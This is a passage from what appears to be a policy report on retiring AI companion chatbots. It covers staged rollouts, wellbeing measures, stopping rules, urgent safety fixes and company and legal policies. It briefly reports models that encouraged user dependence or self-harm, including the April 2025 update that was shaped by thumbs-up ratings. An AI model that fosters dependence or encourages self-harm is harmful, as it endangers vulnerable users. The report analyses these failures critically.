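The table assumes that 1.8 million users are attached and that one in ten agrees to answer questionnaires. The last column gives the smallest difference in wellbeing that each stage would have an 80% chance of detecting.

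| Share of accounts with the new version | Minimum duration | Attached users in each group | Detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Four weeks | 18,000 | 0.09 |
| 5% | Two weeks | 90,000 | 0.04 |
| 25% | Two weeks | 450,000 | 0.02 |

Even the first stage could detect an effect as small as the benefit people got from four weeks without Facebook in the 2018 experiment. That stage lasts longest because distress can fade or build up over the first fortnight. With 30 days' notice, everyone would have the new version about 12 weeks after the announcement. The old version could stay available on request for another 30 days, and everyone should know that end date from the start.

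#### What to measure

MIT Media Lab's *Affective Use and Emotional Wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users that measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. These measures are a good starting point, but the provider should add short questionnaires on depression and grief. It should ask all the questions before it announces the change, so that the news doesn't affect the baseline, and repeat them after two weeks, four weeks and three months.

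The update would succeed if people became less dependent and spent more time with others without becoming lonelier or more depressed. A fall in use alone would not show success, because people might have moved to a less careful app. Thumbs-up ratings should play little part in the decision, given what happened in April 2025.

The provider should compare everyone given the new version, including those who switched back, with everyone kept on the old one. Excluding those who switched back would remove the people who disliked the new version most and make the change look better than it was.

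#### When to stop

Before the rollout starts, the provider should write down which results would make it stop, because it has no result to defend yet. It might stop expanding the rollout if attached users with the new version became at least 0.1 standard deviations lonelier or more depressed than the comparison group, or if many more of them showed signs of suicidal planning.

Suppose 2% of attached users normally show such signs each week, which would be 360 of the 18,000 in each group. The provider could expect to detect an increase of about

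2.8 × √(2 × 360) ≈ 75 people

or roughly a fifth, within a week. A smaller increase would take longer to detect. Clinicians should also review a sample of the conversations, because a new assistant that asks more questions about distress may bring more suicidal thoughts to light without causing any.

Checking every week makes a false alarm more likely. But if the old version is fairly safe, a false alarm only delays the rollout, so the threshold for pausing can be low. Under the same rule, the provider should speed up the rollout if people on the old version are doing clearly worse, since keeping a comparison group on a harmful version would be hard to justify.

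### Urgent safety fixes

A model that encourages people to harm themselves should not stay in use for 30 days so that users can say goodbye to it. In April 2025, OpenAI rightly changed the system prompt and restored the previous version without notice. Few people could have become attached to the new version in three days, and the previous one was ready to use.

An urgent fix should still be as narrow as the danger allows. Routing a dangerous conversation to a safer model leaves the rest of the relationship unchanged, whereas Luka removed erotic roleplay for every Replika user. The provider should explain the fix in the app on the same day, say whether it is permanent and offer support to those affected. If the old version is dangerous, the provider can't offer it, but it can still let people export their conversations.

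Companies may be tempted to call a change urgent to avoid giving notice. One check is how long the company has known about the problem. A company that left a model running for six months after learning of a fault would have trouble arguing that it couldn't wait another two weeks. It would have a much better argument if it had discovered the fault yesterday.

### Whether gentle transitions prolong harm

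If a product is making people more isolated, a month's notice prolongs that isolation by a month. Critics can also argue that a gentle ending rewards attachment. If the loudest and most distressed users get their old model back, other users learn that showing distress gets results, and the provider learns not to disturb attached users. A farewell written in the companion's voice may confirm users' belief that somebody is leaving. A company that earns subscription revenue from dependent users also has an obvious motive to describe a slow withdrawal as kind.

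Much of this objection is right about open-ended access to a harmful model, which is how critics see GPT-4o's restoration. It is less convincing as an objection to caring for users in general, because a provider can end a dangerous feature immediately and still explain why, let users keep their records and put them in touch with someone who can help.

There is also no good evidence that advance notice or an export makes people more attached. Rewarding attachment would matter most if people decided how attached to become based on how the company might treat them at the end, which seems unlikely. But the company does respond to incentives, and if it has to pay for a careful ending, it has more reason not to encourage dependence.

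The objection hardly applies when a provider retires a model only because it is old or expensive, since the provider doesn't claim that a few more weeks of access would hurt anyone. OpenAI's stated reasons for retiring GPT-4o suggest that it was such a case.

### Company policies and the law in late 2026

Software companies already have a routine for withdrawing tools that other programs depend on. Wu cites research recommending that they first mark a tool as deprecated, meaning that it still works but will be removed later, so that developers have time to move to an alternative. Wu points out that this may not be enough for a chatbot's users, whose habits and shared history may not transfer to a new model even if it can do all the same tasks.

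In its January 2026 retirement notice, OpenAI promised always to be clear about "what's changing and when", but it did not commit to a minimum notice period. Its release notes, OpenAI (2026), show that on 10 February, three days before retiring GPT-4o, it also made the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded". Publishing this kept OpenAI's promise to announce subtle changes, but anyone who had spent the notice period getting used to GPT-5.2 then had to adjust again. A provider could easily avoid this by leaving the replacement unchanged for a few weeks before and after a retirement.

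OpenAI has also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. This should help the company avoid releasing another model that encourages dependence, but the tests don't measure what happens to users when an old model is withdrawn.

In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published commitments on how it retires models. It promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed. Its reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model, as well as research, safety and the possible welfare of the models themselves. In its policy for developers, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model.

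Preserving a model's weights makes it possible to bring the model back, but doesn't give users a right to talk to it. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it kept available to paying users after formally retiring it in January 2026. That decision applied to one model, and there are no published measurements of how it affected users. Anthropic's policy is stronger than OpenAI's on preservation and notice for developers, but neither company has promised ordinary users a transition like the one in the worked example.

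The main American laws on companion chatbots do not fill this gap. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

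California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must publish their procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. For users they know are minors, they must also provide reminders to take breaks and protection from sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it may cover some general assistants as well as dedicated companion apps.

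As enacted, neither law requires notice, an export, a refund or access to an old version when a provider retires a model or closes a service. China's rules do require notice but set no minimum period. The American rules on responding to suicidal users could still help some people during a withdrawal. A user in California who tells a companion in its last week that they want to die should get a referral to a crisis service. Users lose that protection if the whole service closes, which is when some may need it most.
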